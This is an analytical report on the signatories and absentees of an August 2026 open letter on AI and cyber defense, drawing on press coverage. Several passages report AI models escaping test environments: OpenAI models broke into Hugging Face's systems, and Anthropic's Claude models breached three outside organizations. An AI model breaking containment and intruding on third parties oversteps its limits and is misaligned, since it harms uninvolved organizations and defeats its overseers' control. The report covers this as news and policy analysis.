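# Who signed, and who did not sign, the August 2026 open letter on AI and cyber defense

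## What the letter says and how its list of signatories grew

OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* is an open letter about the use of AI in cyberattacks, published on August 27, 2026. More than 100 organizations signed it on the first day, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; its rivals Anthropic, Google and Microsoft; many large security software companies; and some banks, payment firms and consultancies. The signatories said that AI would soon make attacks much more frequent and more skilled, and that defenders had a short time to use the same technology to repair their systems first.

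When the letter was published, Meta and xAI, which also train advanced AI models, had not signed it. Neither had Nvidia, Apple or most of the largest US banks. No hospital, water utility or government was on the list, although hospitals and water plants are the signatories' main examples of what is at risk and one of the letter's four sets of requests is addressed to governments.

Published counts of the signatories range from 116 to more than 150, mostly because the list grew after publication. OpenAI kept accepting names and decided which ones to add. Any statement that a company did or did not sign therefore needs a date, and a missing name is weak evidence of a refusal to sign.

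### The warning and the requests

In July 2026, the month before the letter, OpenAI models escaped an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download; Hugging Face later recovered traces of about 17,600 actions over five days, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access*. OpenAI published its full technical report on the incident on August 26, the day before the letter, and conceded that it could have reacted sooner, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026) reported. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed comparable escapes during tests, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). None of this appears in the letter, though Hugging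 Face signed it.

The signatories forecast that "in the coming months" AI-enabled attacks will become "far more widespread and sophisticated" as models around the world improve. But they also describe what they call the defenders' window, in which system owners who act now can use the same models to find weaknesses before attackers do.

The forecast comes without figures. CircleID's *More Than 100 Organizations Call for Global Surge in AI-Assisted Cyber Defense* noted that the timeframe is the signatories' own judgment, not an independent finding. The security writer Davi Ottenheimer complained on his blog, flyingpenguin, that several signatories had suffered well-documented breaches but contributed no data from them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026) cited two pieces of outside evidence. On August 18, three US agencies warned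 that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against a line of Siemens industrial controllers, with water utilities among the exposed sectors. CrowdStrike, a security company that signed the letter, found that in the first half of 2026 attackers picked up 88% of newly published demonstration exploits within 48 hours. The agencies' warning is good evidence that attackers already use AI against the kind of equipment the signatories worry about. CrowdStrike's figure measures speed but does not isolate AI's contribution to it. Neither shows how much worse attacks will get, or by when.

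One difficulty with the hopeful half of the message is that flaws still have to be fixed after they are found. John Gallagher of Viakoo, a company that secures industrial and connected devices, told SiliconANGLE that in critical infrastructure "the current pace of remediation is glacial". Operators have to negotiate maintenance windows, and a plant that fails to restart can be very expensive. The signatories partly anticipate this, recommending "compensating controls", meaning other safeguards placed around the weak spot, where an operator cannot patch a system without interrupting an essential service. These controls help with systems that cannot be patched, but they do little to speed up the remediation Gallagher describes.

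After the warning, the letter sets out three principles. First, existing security practice will not be enough, because old bugs, excessive permissions, unpatched software and weak login checks have piled up while security teams lacked money and staff. Second, more defenders should have AI that can do security work, and should share tools and verified fixes so that one organization's repair protects many others. Third, the response has to be collective and international. Under this last principle, the signatories also say that the worldwide advance of cyber capabilities "can be a net positive", since no single company should control the future.

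The letter's remedy is wider distribution of capable models among defenders. The signatories do not ask developers to slow down or withhold models, although some AI companies had recently asked governments for rules that would slow the technology's pace. TechRadar's *OpenAI reveals group calling for greater cybersecurity protection against AI* described the letter as the next best thing to a slowdown, since requests for one had made little progress.

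The letter makes practical requests of four groups. The first is every organization, including all the signatories. The letter asks each one to make cyber defense a matter for its top leadership and work on it with the urgency of a live incident. Each should fix its most dangerous weaknesses first and check that the fixes hold, demand more of the software it buys or writes (including AI-written code), and limit each user and program to the access it needs. To control costs, the letter suggests using cheaper models for broad coverage and saving the most capable ones for the hardest problems.

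The signatories want security companies and their technology partners to keep testing their defenses against the most capable models and to make AI-based protection usable for operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, water, power and communications. They also want these companies to share threat intelligence and to measure progress by how many organizations they protect, how fast they contain attacks and whether the fixes work, although nobody has the job of collecting those measurements.

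The letter says governments should coordinate defense at every level, pay for it where essential services cannot, and "impose costs on attackers". It also asks them to speed up the expansion of "trusted access programs", in which an AI developer gives its strongest cyber-capable models only to defenders it has approved. OpenAI has run one, Trusted Access for Cyber, since February 2026, and Anthropic announced another, Project Glasswing, in April, so both companies have an obvious commercial interest in this request.

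The last group is the frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general models. They should provide "responsible model access", significant funding, training and hands-on support, especially to defenders of critical infrastructure who lack resources. They should also build tools for monitoring AI agents, make each agent's identity traceable, and share threat assessments with governments, security partners and the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software.

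The wording of this last set of requests may have changed on the first day. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported on August 27 that the letter asked frontier companies to give defenders their most capable response models during major cyber incidents. The copy of OpenAI's page stored under that date has only "responsible model access", and Welch (2026), in *OpenAI and Over 100 Tech Companies Call for Collective Action*, quoted the same milder phrase on August 28. Two other accounts include parts of the stronger request. SiliconANGLE referred to support during live incidents, and 吕 (2026), in *百余家科技巨头联名警告*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, described opening the strongest response models to defenders in a major incident. But SiliconANGLE cites Axios, and 吕's account is so similar to Axios' that it probably draws on it. Axios may have worked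 from an advance draft, or OpenAI may have edited the page after publication.

The difference matters because outsiders could check whether a developer had opened its best model to a hospital under attack, while the developer itself decides what counts as "responsible" access. If some organizations approved a draft containing the stronger request, the public text is not quite what they agreed to.

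Neither version of the letter bound its signatories to anything. Axios noted on the first day that they had made no commitments, set no deadlines and announced no specific investments. TechInformed added that the text leaves open which signatories will supply the funding and hands-on help, and when. SecurityWeek's headline, *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge*, is misleading because it calls the letter a pledge. The letter directs its requests to broad groups, under a line about what the signatories "think needs to happen next", and the frontier developers who signed are asking themselves for money and access. Alongside the letter, OpenAI made three promises on its own behalf, not for the other signatories. The SecurityWeek article lists them: subsidized access to its Daybreak cyber models for public bodies, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and critical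 infrastructure operators; a program in which companies can have authorized partners test their defenses with OpenAI's models; and continued publication of security tools and findings.

Critics objected to this gap. In CPO Magazine's *OpenAI*, John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, asked why companies that earn billions from security customers do not offer free threat intelligence, or free services to towns that cannot pay. Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security firm Xcape, said that companies which believe in an urgent new risk should commit substantial resources of their own before asking taxpayers to fund more products. Both points about the letter are fair, and they also affect how to read the list, because signing requires so little of a company that a signature is almost no evidence of how much it would spend on the cause.

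### From 116 names to more than 150

Most of the first reports gave no exact number of signatories. On August 27, Axios, The Philadelphia Inquirer and Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, all wrote "more than 100".

The earliest exact count, 116, appears in OODA Loop's *‘We have a limited window’*, in Financial News' *AI-Driven Hacking Is Spreading, and There Is No Time to Respond* (2026) from South Korea, and in Sina's *116家公司发表联名信* (2026) from China. These are probably not three separate counts, since the OODA Loop and Sina items share so much phrasing that they seem to go back to a single report. Ottenheimer provides better support on flyingpenguin. He also arrived at 116 and tried to verify each name, succeeding for 108 and setting the other eight aside.

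The copy of OpenAI's page stored under the date August 27 has 128 names, and it is the fullest version of the list for which every name is known. If the date is right, the list grew by twelve within its first day. Several press counts fit this. *오픈AI·구글 등 120곳 "AI 사이버 공격 공동 대응해야* (정, 2026), a Korean report that cites Reuters, put the number at 120-odd on August 28. TechRadar reported "over 120" the same day, and SecurityWeek reported "nearly 130" in an undated article.

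Articles published later do not reliably give more recent counts, because outlets that rewrite other outlets' stories repeat the number in the original. On the morning of August 28, Korean time, Financial News reported 116 signatories at 8:12, and 정 reported 120-odd fifteen minutes later. Sina reported 116 again less than half an hour after that.

The longest available list names 128 signatories, but two outlets reported higher counts. Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security*, online by August 28, put the number at more than 130 besides OpenAI. Either the list had grown by then or someone rounded up. TechInformed gave the highest figure in an article online by September 2, which counted OpenAI and "more than 150 other organizations", or at least 152 in all. That would mean at least 24 signatories joined after the 128-name list, but neither outlet published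 a full list of them.

| Date | Count | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| August 27 | "more than 100" | Axios, The Philadelphia Inquirer, Crellin |
| August 27–28 | 116 | OODA Loop, Financial News, Sina, flyingpenguin |
| August 27 (stored copy) | 128 | OpenAI's page |
| August 28 | 120-odd; "over 120" | 정; TechRadar |
| Undated | "nearly 130" | SecurityWeek |
| By August 28 | "more than 130", besides OpenAI | Telecompaper |
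| By September 2 | "more than 150", besides OpenAI | TechInformed |

The two lists that include names differ in both directions. The Spanish bank BBVA, the ride-hailing company Uber, the AI data company Scale AI and the IT services firms NTT DATA and HCLTech are on the 128-name list but not among the 108 names that Ottenheimer verified. National Australia Bank is on his list but not on the 128-name list. The bank may have withdrawn, OpenAI may have taken the name down, or Ottenheimer may have misidentified an entry. The lists alone don't show which. If the bank was originally listed, it is the only known departure.

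Nokia and Samsung may have joined later. CircleID named Nokia, the network equipment maker, among the backers on August 29. Nokia is not on the 128-name list, and flyingpenguin counts it among the absent telecom companies, so it seems to have been added within two days of publication, though CircleID could also have made a mistake. The evidence for Samsung is much weaker. It comes from AskFuzz's *AI giants urge global action against cyber threats*, a digest of other outlets' reporting, and no stronger source supports it. CPO Magazine wrote that the signatories included big names from energy, but this seems to be wrong, since the 128-name list contains no energy company.

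### What kinds of organization signed

Ottenheimer sorted the signatories into 28 sectors but put some companies in more than one, so adding up his rows would give too high a total. Okta, for example, appears under both identity and security, and IBM under both cloud computing and consulting. The table below takes the 108 names he verified, 87 of them American, and counts each once under its main business. The last column shows the sectors of the five companies mentioned above that are on the 128-name list but not among his 108. At least sixteen other names on that list are missing from his 108, so the table is a breakdown of the early list and only a rough guide to the later one.

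| Sector | Early names | Who they are | Also on the 128-name list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vendors | 41 | 1Password, Abnormal AI, Aikido, Akamai, APIsec, Calif, Cantina Security, Cato Networks, Check Point, Cloaked, Cloudflare, Cogent Security, Corridor, Cotool, CrowdStrike, Cyera, Darktrace, depthfirst, Dropzone.ai, F5, Fortinet, HackerOne, Obsidian Security, Octane Security, Okta, Outtake AI, Palo Alto Networks, Proofpoint, Prophet Security, RunSybil, SentinelOne, Snyk, Socket, Sophos, SpecterOps, Tenable, Tenzai, Trail of Bits, TrendAI, XBOW, Zscaler | |
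| Cloud and business software | 14 | Adobe, AWS, Elastic, Figma, Google, IBM, Incident.io, Microsoft, Oracle, Red Hat, SAP, ServiceNow, Snowflake, Vercel | |
| AI models, tools and data | 10 | Anthropic, Cognition, EXA.ai, Factory, Hugging Face, Lovable, Mercor, OpenAI, Perplexity, Replit | Scale AI |
| Consulting and IT services | 8 | Accenture, Capgemini, Cognizant, KPMG, Oliver Wyman, PwC, Unisys, WWT | HCLTech, NTT DATA |
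| Payments, brokerage and market infrastructure | 8 | Block, The Clearing House, DTCC, FIS, Fiserv, Mastercard, Robinhood, Visa | |
| Banks | 6 | Capital One, Citi, Fifth Third Bank, National Australia Bank (not among the 128), Nationwide Building Society, U.S. Bank | BBVA |
| Networks and internet infrastructure | 6 | Cape, Cisco, Deutsche Telekom, Equinix, GoDaddy, Lumen Technologies | |
| Chips and hardware | 5 | AMD, Arm, Broadcom, Dell, Micron | |
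| Investment firms | 3 | Advent International, Citadel, ExodusPoint | |
| Insurance and credit data | 3 | Marsh, TransUnion, Zurich Insurance Company | |
| Commerce, transport and manufacturing | 3 | Flexport, General Motors, Shopify | Uber |
| Nonprofit | 1 | Center for Internet Security | |

Security vendors are by far the largest group, at 41 of 108. A few placements are judgment calls. Cloudflare, Akamai and F5 carry or manage internet traffic as well as protecting it, and moving them to the network row would reduce the number of security vendors to 38. Technology companies, including security vendors, consultants and IT firms, make up 84 of the 108, and finance another 20. The other four are General Motors, the freight company Flexport, the online shopping platform Shopify and the Center for Internet Security.

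### What a single name stands for

OpenAI's page lists the names under the heading "Supporting organizations", and an organization can be a whole corporate group or only part of one. Welch and Sina both counted Amazon among the companies behind the letter, but the name on the list is Amazon Web Services, its cloud computing business. Amazon's retail business has therefore not made even the loose commitment that the signatories have. KPMG appears on the 128-name list as KPMG LLP, a name used by national member firms, including the American one, and not by the worldwide network.

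Other groups appear twice. IBM and its software subsidiary Red Hat both signed, as did the insurance broker Marsh and the consultancy Oliver Wyman, which belong to one group. Darktrace, Sophos and Proofpoint signed separately, but the investment firm that owns all three, Thoma Bravo, did not sign. The number of names is therefore somewhat larger than the number of independent decisions to sign, although a subsidiary may well decide for itself.

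The same problem affects lists of who is missing. flyingpenguin lists GitHub among the absent developer platforms and Wiz among the absent security companies, but Microsoft owns GitHub, Google owns Wiz, and both parent companies signed. It also lists the Japanese telecom group NTT as absent, although NTT's subsidiary NTT DATA is on the 128-name list. Whether NTT signed depends on whether the name includes its subsidiaries.

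The list of names also doesn't show why each organization signed, though some have explained their reasons. In *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, a post for the security company Sophos, Peterson attributed the company's signature to a long-held belief that openness makes the security community stronger. TechInformed reported that 1Password, which sells password management software, used the occasion to point to its existing integrations with AI products. A company can easily both believe in openness and want to promote its products.

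### Why a missing name is not a refusal

Organizers said on the day of publication that they would add more names, according to SiliconANGLE. By August 29, OpenAI had put an open invitation to sign on the page. Submissions were "subject to approval", though the page gives no criteria, and approved organizations would be listed by name without a logo. This suggests that the first signatories had been displayed with logos and had joined some other way, presumably after OpenAI or one of its partners approached them directly.

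OpenAI therefore influenced who was on the list at both stages, since it led the effort to gather the first names and screened the later ones. No list of the organizations it approached seems to be public, so the share that agreed to sign is unknown. The 116 signatories would be nearly all of the organizations invited if OpenAI asked 120, but only about one in nine if it asked a thousand.

Outsiders cannot tell why an organization was absent from the list on a given date. It may never have heard from OpenAI, or it may have declined to sign. It may have liked the text but still been waiting for its lawyers when the page went up. After the invitation appeared, it may have applied and been turned down, or still been waiting for an answer.

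Ottenheimer, writing on flyingpenguin, considers only two reasons why the hospitals and utilities named as victims did not sign. Either they were never asked, which he says would make the letter a sales pitch presented as a coalition, or they were asked and declined, which he says would mean they do not believe the forecast. The second conclusion does not follow, because a hospital could accept the whole forecast and still have a policy against signing corporate letters. Later he ignores the possibility that organizations were never asked, writing that Apple, Nvidia and JPMorgan "declined" to endorse the letter and that FedEx and Maersk, which suffered some of the largest documented losses from the NotPetya attack, "said no". He offers no evidence that anyone had asked these companies.

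His list of absentees is still useful as an early record of who was absent, but such a record can quickly become outdated. Nokia was on his list, and if CircleID is right, it was on OpenAI's list of supporters by August 29. Showing that a company refused would take more direct evidence, such as a statement from the company or OpenAI, or a reporter's account of an invitation turned down.

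## OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face

The AI developers that signed the letter know a lot about AI-enabled attacks because they build and test the models that could carry them out. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, had learned that summer that their own models had broken into other organizations' systems. That experience gives their warning some authority, but it also gives them a reason to draw attention away from their mistakes.

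### OpenAI

OpenAI led the campaign for the open letter while US officials were questioning it about its models' attack on Hugging Face. On July 31, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for a briefing. They were worried that the models had overcome their controls and that OpenAI seemed not to have noticed in time to stop the attack. Three days later, the Attorneys General of 15 states (2026), including Texas and Florida, wrote to Altman that the company had "unleashed an experimental artificial intelligence model" without reasonable controls. Representative Greg Casar sent his own questions on August 10. OpenAI replied on August 31, four days after the open letter came out. Casar called the reply insufficient, writing that the company had not released the logs he wanted and that what it did provide revealed "significant security errors".

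By organizing a collective defense, OpenAI could present itself as part of the answer to a problem that these officials blamed it for. It also had products to sell. SiliconANGLE pointed out that OpenAI, through Daybreak, and most of the vendors on the list already sold AI security products. But a letter about AI attacks risked reminding everyone of OpenAI's own attacks, and some reports did mention both. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), for instance, set the signatories' warning next to OpenAI's admission that it could have reacted sooner.

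*The Defender's Window*, an undated post on OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman's personal blog, gives the fullest account of the company's reasoning. Brockman wrote that the Hugging Face incident showed that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in real attacks, and that it previewed what ordinary attackers would be able to do within months. OpenAI had tried to give defenders a head start by releasing its cyber capabilities only to people it trusted. Since then, other companies had released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with cyber capabilities only a few months behind the best. Brockman expected another such model at the end of August. On this view, defenders have a short head start, which they will waste if they wait.

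Brockman gave the example of asking a publicly available OpenAI model to check his own website, a simple static site. The model found 13 issues in about 15 minutes, then spent an hour fixing them. He conceded that many of the issues probably could not be exploited on their own. This was also an easy case, because the owner of a personal website can change it without asking anybody, and nobody is hurt if it goes down. It shows that a model can quickly find and fix ordinary configuration mistakes, but it is poor evidence of how well a model would do on a hospital network.

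The post is partly an advertisement. Its ten steps for defenders include adopting OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and applying for Trusted Access for Cyber, although Brockman added that there were plenty of competing products to evaluate. Its argument and wording are also close to the letter's, including the "window" of the title, which suggests that the letter is largely OpenAI's own view, with other signatories added. The main difference is that Brockman began with the Hugging Face incident and wrote openly about OpenAI's misjudgment, while the letter leaves both out.

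### Anthropic

After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic, which The Irish Times called OpenAI's "archrival", checked whether its own models had done anything similar. It found three cases in which a Claude model had breached an outside organization, Crellin reported. Hürriyet Daily News' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* reported that Anthropic did not name the organizations and that the tests were supposed to keep the models away from real-world systems.

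Accounts differ on how the models got out. Crellin wrote that they broke out of their testing environment. In the Chinese press, *OpenAI发布网络防御集体行动公开信* (张静, 2026) reported that Anthropic had connected them to the open internet by mistake, and that the intrusions went back to April. A breakout would be evidence of how hard such models are to contain, but if staff connected them by mistake, the first failure was human, though the models still broke into organizations that had nothing to do with the test. If 张静's dates are right, Anthropic also took up to three months to discover the intrusions, and looked only because a competitor had had an accident.

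Anthropic had also studied misuse of its models by people. AskFuzz cites an Anthropic study of 832 banned accounts, in which the share of attackers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% within a year. These figures are secondhand. They also cover only the people Anthropic caught, so the rise could reflect better detection of skilled attackers rather than an increase in their number.

Anthropic's clearest material interest was in the letter's request that governments help expand trusted access programs. In June the US government had ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos models over alleged national security concerns, which forced it to disable a version of Mythos, according to Satter (2026), in *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber*. A government that followed the letter's advice would instead help extend access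 to more approved users in more places.

By signing, Anthropic accepted OpenAI's lead on a subject where it already had a well-known program, Project Glasswing. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Gates warns of “turbulent AI era;” OpenAI calls for collective action* (2026) described the two efforts as complementary, because the letter is policy advocacy and works at a different level from Glasswing. That seems right, and it means Anthropic gave up little by signing. The company's own reasons are harder to establish. Axios, SiliconANGLE and The Irish Times covered the letter without quoting anyone at Anthropic on why it signed.

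### Google, Microsoft, Hugging Face and the smaller AI companies

Those three outlets quoted nobody from Google, Microsoft or Hugging Face either, so what follows about their motives is inference from their businesses.

Google and Microsoft train AI models, rent out computing power and sell security products, so all of the letter's requests except those to governments apply to them. They also stand to sell a good deal if customers follow the advice. A customer who replaces an aging system, as the letter recommends, may well move to one of their clouds. Chris Hughes of the security company Noma Security told Alger (2026), in *Security Leaders Discuss OpenAI’s Call for Collaboration on Cyber Defense*, that cloud providers, AI labs and security vendors all have an incentive to see security become a business priority, because that means more spending on what they sell.

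But the advice could also hurt these companies. The letter tells organizations to demand more of the software they buy, and many buy theirs from Microsoft. If customers followed that advice, Microsoft would face harder questions about its older products than Anthropic or OpenAI would about theirs.

Hugging Face signed about six weeks after OpenAI's models attacked it. Its signature was valuable to OpenAI because a victim who signs seems to accept the attacker's view of what should happen next. In return, Hugging Face got a request that AI developers share tools and verified fixes with open-source maintainers, many of whom use its site, but nothing that dealt with its own case. Dana Simberkoff, the chief risk officer of the software company AvePoint, told Alger that she would want several safeguards in place before anyone tested such systems against real infrastructure. These included an independent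 review, technical controls to stop a model from crossing boundaries, a duty to report what happened, and liability rules so that outside organizations harmed by a test would not have to bear the cost. Hugging Face was such an organization, and the letter does not address who pays when a test goes wrong.

Hugging Face also had reason to care about what OpenAI left out. Its business is distributing open models, and Brockman's post treats open-weight models as the main reason time is short. Hughes likewise expected open source to give people with little skill the ability to hack. This argument might have led to a letter asking for limits on releasing such models, which Hugging Face could hardly have signed. The published text refers only to "models around the world", asks for no limits on releases, and calls the worldwide spread of cyber capabilities a possible "net positive". This wording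 made it possible for a distributor of open models to sign, though it is unknown whether OpenAI chose it with Hugging Face in mind.

The smaller AI companies have narrower interests. Cognition and Replit sell tools that write software, so the letter's advice to check AI-generated code more strictly affects them directly. Perplexity runs an AI search engine, Scale AI prepares data for training models, and Cerebras makes AI chips. Little in the letter applies to these three beyond what applies to every organization, and their signatures mostly show that support among AI companies went beyond the largest developers.

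### What agreement between rivals is worth

The joint signature can be read as a shared assessment of the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and neither has an obvious reason to make the other look like the leader on security. Each also tests its own models in private, so each could compare the forecast with results the other had not seen. If Anthropic or Google had believed that serious AI-enabled attacks were years away, it would have had the evidence to say so and a competitive motive to embarrass OpenAI, but both companies signed.

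The signatories say they acted together because the problem is too big for any one of them. According to AskFuzz, Altman wrote on X when the letter came out that this was a critical moment for cyber defense with AI, that little time remained, and that only an urgent and intense collective response would work. AskFuzz also reported that he was willing to work with competitors. Brockman wrote that "No company can do this alone" and asked AI labs, security vendors, other businesses and software maintainers to share what they find. The letter also treats having several strong developers as healthy, since "no single company should control the future". The company that led the effort probably also meant this to reassure the competitors it wanted on the list.

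The agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears, because these companies have worked together before when it suited all of them. In April, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they had founded with Microsoft in 2023. They wanted to detect Chinese competitors who were distilling American models, which means using the models' outputs to improve their own. Neither that effort nor the letter required any company to sacrifice anything. The rivals also have financial ties, since Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Google has done the same in Anthropic.

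The joint signature makes it unlikely that the warning is a maneuver by OpenAI against its competitors, but AI developers as a group could still benefit from alarm about AI attacks. Better evidence on that point comes from people who don't sell AI models. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning, quoted by Crellin: "The timeline is not years, it is months." Satter reported that around the same time CISA, the US cyber defense agency, cut the time officials have to deal with serious vulnerabilities in their networks to three days, citing AI threats. That deadline burdens the officials who have to meet it, which makes it more persuasive than a signature. But the agencies may have learned part of what they know from the developers, so even this evidence isn't fully independent.

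### The charge of shifting blame

Jake Williams, who teaches at the security research firm IANS Research, does not dispute that AI is changing security. He told CPO Magazine that the constant warnings mix real threats with hype, and that the AI labs behind the letter have a conflict of interest because their agents had recently escaped their control. He suspects the labs of shifting the story from "we screwed up" to the idea that AI-powered break-ins are inevitable.

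The last part of this, that the signatories wanted the public to give up, does not fit the letter. They say that attacks will increase, but also that defenders who act decisively can make the digital world "much more secure", and most of the letter lists things to do. Williams is also too broad about who had failed. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed incidents, but the third developer The Irish Times named in its review of recent cases was Meta, which did not sign.

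His suspicion about the change of subject has more support. The letter attributes the danger to improving models "around the world" and to weaknesses in other people's systems. Both are real causes, but the letter mentions no developer's incident, including that two of the leading signatories had let their own models into third parties' networks.

The letter makes demands of AI developers, and CPO Magazine credited OpenAI with not sparing itself. In the published text, the paragraph addressed to OpenAI and its peers is the shortest of the four, although SiliconANGLE wrote that the list for frontier developers "runs longest". It has 64 words, while the other three groups get between 91 and 102 each. Part of it relates to what went wrong in the summer. It says developers should make each agent's identity traceable, share good practice in continuous monitoring and invest in "authorized testing".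 Better monitoring would have answered the complaint from the House Democrats that OpenAI failed to catch its models in the act.

The paragraph does not ask developers to keep their own models contained during tests, let outsiders review dangerous tests in advance, or report escapes publicly. The only disclosure it mentions is "private disclosure". In CPO Magazine's own view, better guardrails and monitoring by the developers and their testing partners could have contained every incident so far. If so, the paragraph omits the most relevant advice for the companies leading the list.

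In OpenAI's defense, it had published a full technical report on the incident the day before. Its argument also predated the attack on Hugging Face. An action plan that OpenAI issued in April, three months before the attack, already had "democratizing cyber defense" and coordination between government and industry as its first two pillars. The incident may still have affected when OpenAI published the letter and how hard it worked to collect names.

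John Gallagher of Viakoo told Alger that the letter seemed designed for "self-serving PR" and perhaps to shift liability in advance from the AI developer to the organizations about to be attacked. An open letter cannot change anyone's legal liability, but in a dispute over blame, a developer might point out that it had told a breached company to fix its systems. The company's lawyers could use the same letter to show that the developer had foreseen the harm.

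Gallagher was sharper about the timing. He said a developer that aggressively releases stronger models while warning that only months remain is "Kind of like an arsonist selling fire extinguishers." The comparison is unfair about intent, because nobody has suggested that OpenAI wanted its models to attack Hugging Face, but it is fairer about the business, because OpenAI sells both the capability and the protection. CPO Magazine reported that many of the agents involved in the summer's incidents were by then available to the general public.

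By Brockman's account, others are only a few months behind, so the dangerous capability will arrive whether or not OpenAI releases anything. That argument is reasonable, but it omits the effect that releases may have on competitors. The developers' joint work against distillation rests on the belief that competitors catch up partly by learning from American models. If so, the developers' own releases help set the pace of the "models around the world" that the letter warns about. A few months also matter a great deal when the window is supposed to last only months. In July, more than 1,100 people working in AI had signed a different open letter that, according to 张静, asked for the technical and governance tools to slow development if necessary. The cyber defense letter makes no such request.

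Gallagher nonetheless accepts the warning itself and wants urgent action. The remedy he recommends is automated repair of connected devices, which is Viakoo's business.

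## CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and the other security vendors

Security vendors are the largest group of signatories, with at least 41 of the 128 names on the stored copy of OpenAI's page, or about a third. This count includes each company once, and only if security is its main business, so it includes Cloudflare but not Microsoft. It is based on the names that Ottenheimer verified and may be a little low. The fuller list has about fifteen more names that could include vendors, which would raise the share to at most 44%. Viakoo, another security vendor, did not sign.

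A looser rule would also include signatories that sell security alongside other products or services. That adds at least eleven names: Cisco, Google, IBM, Microsoft, five consultancies with security practices, OpenAI and Anthropic. The total would then be at least 52, or 41%.

These shares may not hold for later versions of the list. Rob Smith's opinion piece for the trade publication CyberScoop, *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire* (2026), put the number of signatories at more than 200 by September 1. That is the highest published count. TechInformed reported 150-odd at about the same time.

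### Who the vendors are

The best-known vendors on the list are established companies. CrowdStrike and SentinelOne watch customers' computers for signs of a break-in. Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Check Point built their businesses on firewalls, which filter the traffic entering and leaving a network. Zscaler inspects that traffic in its own cloud. Okta manages logins. Sophos sells to organizations of every size and says it has more than 625,000 customers.

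Cloudflare, Akamai and F5 sell security and also handle internet traffic, which makes them part of "the infrastructure that powers the internet" that the signatories say is in danger. As Ottenheimer recounts on flyingpenguin, F5 disclosed in October 2025 that a state-backed attacker had kept long-term access to the company's BIG-IP development systems and had taken source code. An attacker who steals a vendor's source code can search it for flaws to use against the vendor's customers, so a security company can be a more valuable target than most of the organizations it protects.

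Ottenheimer counts another 15 signatories as young companies built around AI. XBOW, RunSybil and Tenzai sell AI agents that attack a customer's systems, with permission, to find weak points before criminals do. depthfirst looks for flaws in software, and Dropzone.ai and Prophet Security use AI to investigate the alerts that pile up for security teams. Tenzai raised $75 million in seed funding in November 2025. By Ottenheimer's account, its pitch was that companies spend five dollars on security services for every dollar on products, and that AI can take over the services. The letter's second principle, that AI brings specialist skills to more defenders, closely resembles the business plan of such a company.

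About ten vendors fit none of these descriptions. For instance, HackerOne runs programs that pay outside researchers to report bugs, and Trail of Bits audits software.

### Why they say they signed

Vendors are well placed to know what attackers are doing because they see attacks on thousands of customers. The day before the letter came out, senior people at Palo Alto Networks told Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*, that the company's own tests of the most capable models had worried them, as had attacks in which criminals used commercial AI tools. Sam Rubin, who runs its threat intelligence arm, called the change "a generational shift in cybersecurity" but gave no figures.

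CrowdStrike has published an 88% figure, but accounts differ on what it measures. SiliconANGLE presented it as a share of new demonstration exploits. Smith says that, of the attacks CrowdStrike observed on flaws with a public demonstration exploit, 88% came within 48 hours of the exploit's publication. Smith's version is more specific but a weaker claim, since attackers may have ignored many published exploits. It is still bad news for defenders because, as Smith points out, 48 hours is shorter than most organizations' windows for making changes to their systems. He also cites React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software. In the four days after its disclosure, CrowdStrike logged more than 800 leads for its investigators across more than 80 victim organizations.

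Sophos gave the fullest explanation for signing. In its post, Peterson tied the letter to the company's earlier work, such as SOREL-20M, a collection of 20 million files that Sophos released with the security company ReversingLabs in 2020 so that researchers could train software to detect malware. He argued that a powerful model does little for defense if only a few specialized organizations can use it safely, and that finding a weakness is of limited value until somebody fixes it and checks the fix. He then presented Sophos Fusion, a product he called "the industry's most complete AI-native cybersecurity defense system", as an example of these principles.

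Peterson wrote that by signing, Sophos commits itself to making cyber defenses more effective, accessible and trustworthy. That goes further than the letter, which is not binding, but he gave no date or number.

Peterson writes in his post that the letter asks organizations to be careful in automating more of their work and to keep people answerable for important decisions, and that Sophos agrees. The text on OpenAI's page has no such request. Peterson may have been summarizing loosely, or he may have worked from an earlier draft. An earlier draft would fit with Axios' report of a request to frontier developers that is also missing from the public text.

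1Password (2026) announced its signature on August 28 and emphasized different parts of the letter: least privilege, strong access controls, and AI agents whose identities can be traced. These are the parts closest to its own business of managing passwords and other credentials. At the same time, it promoted integrations with tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and the coding assistant Cursor. According to TechInformed, these integrations let an AI agent log in to a system without seeing the password.

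At least one request could cost vendors money, because the signatories want security companies to share threat intelligence, which several of them sell. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who thought the signatories should have gone much further, told CPO Magazine that the call for more open sharing was the one recommendation that "actually has some teeth to it". If a vendor began giving away intelligence it used to sell, that would be better evidence of its sincerity than a blog post.

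### Ottenheimer's argument about sellers and buyers

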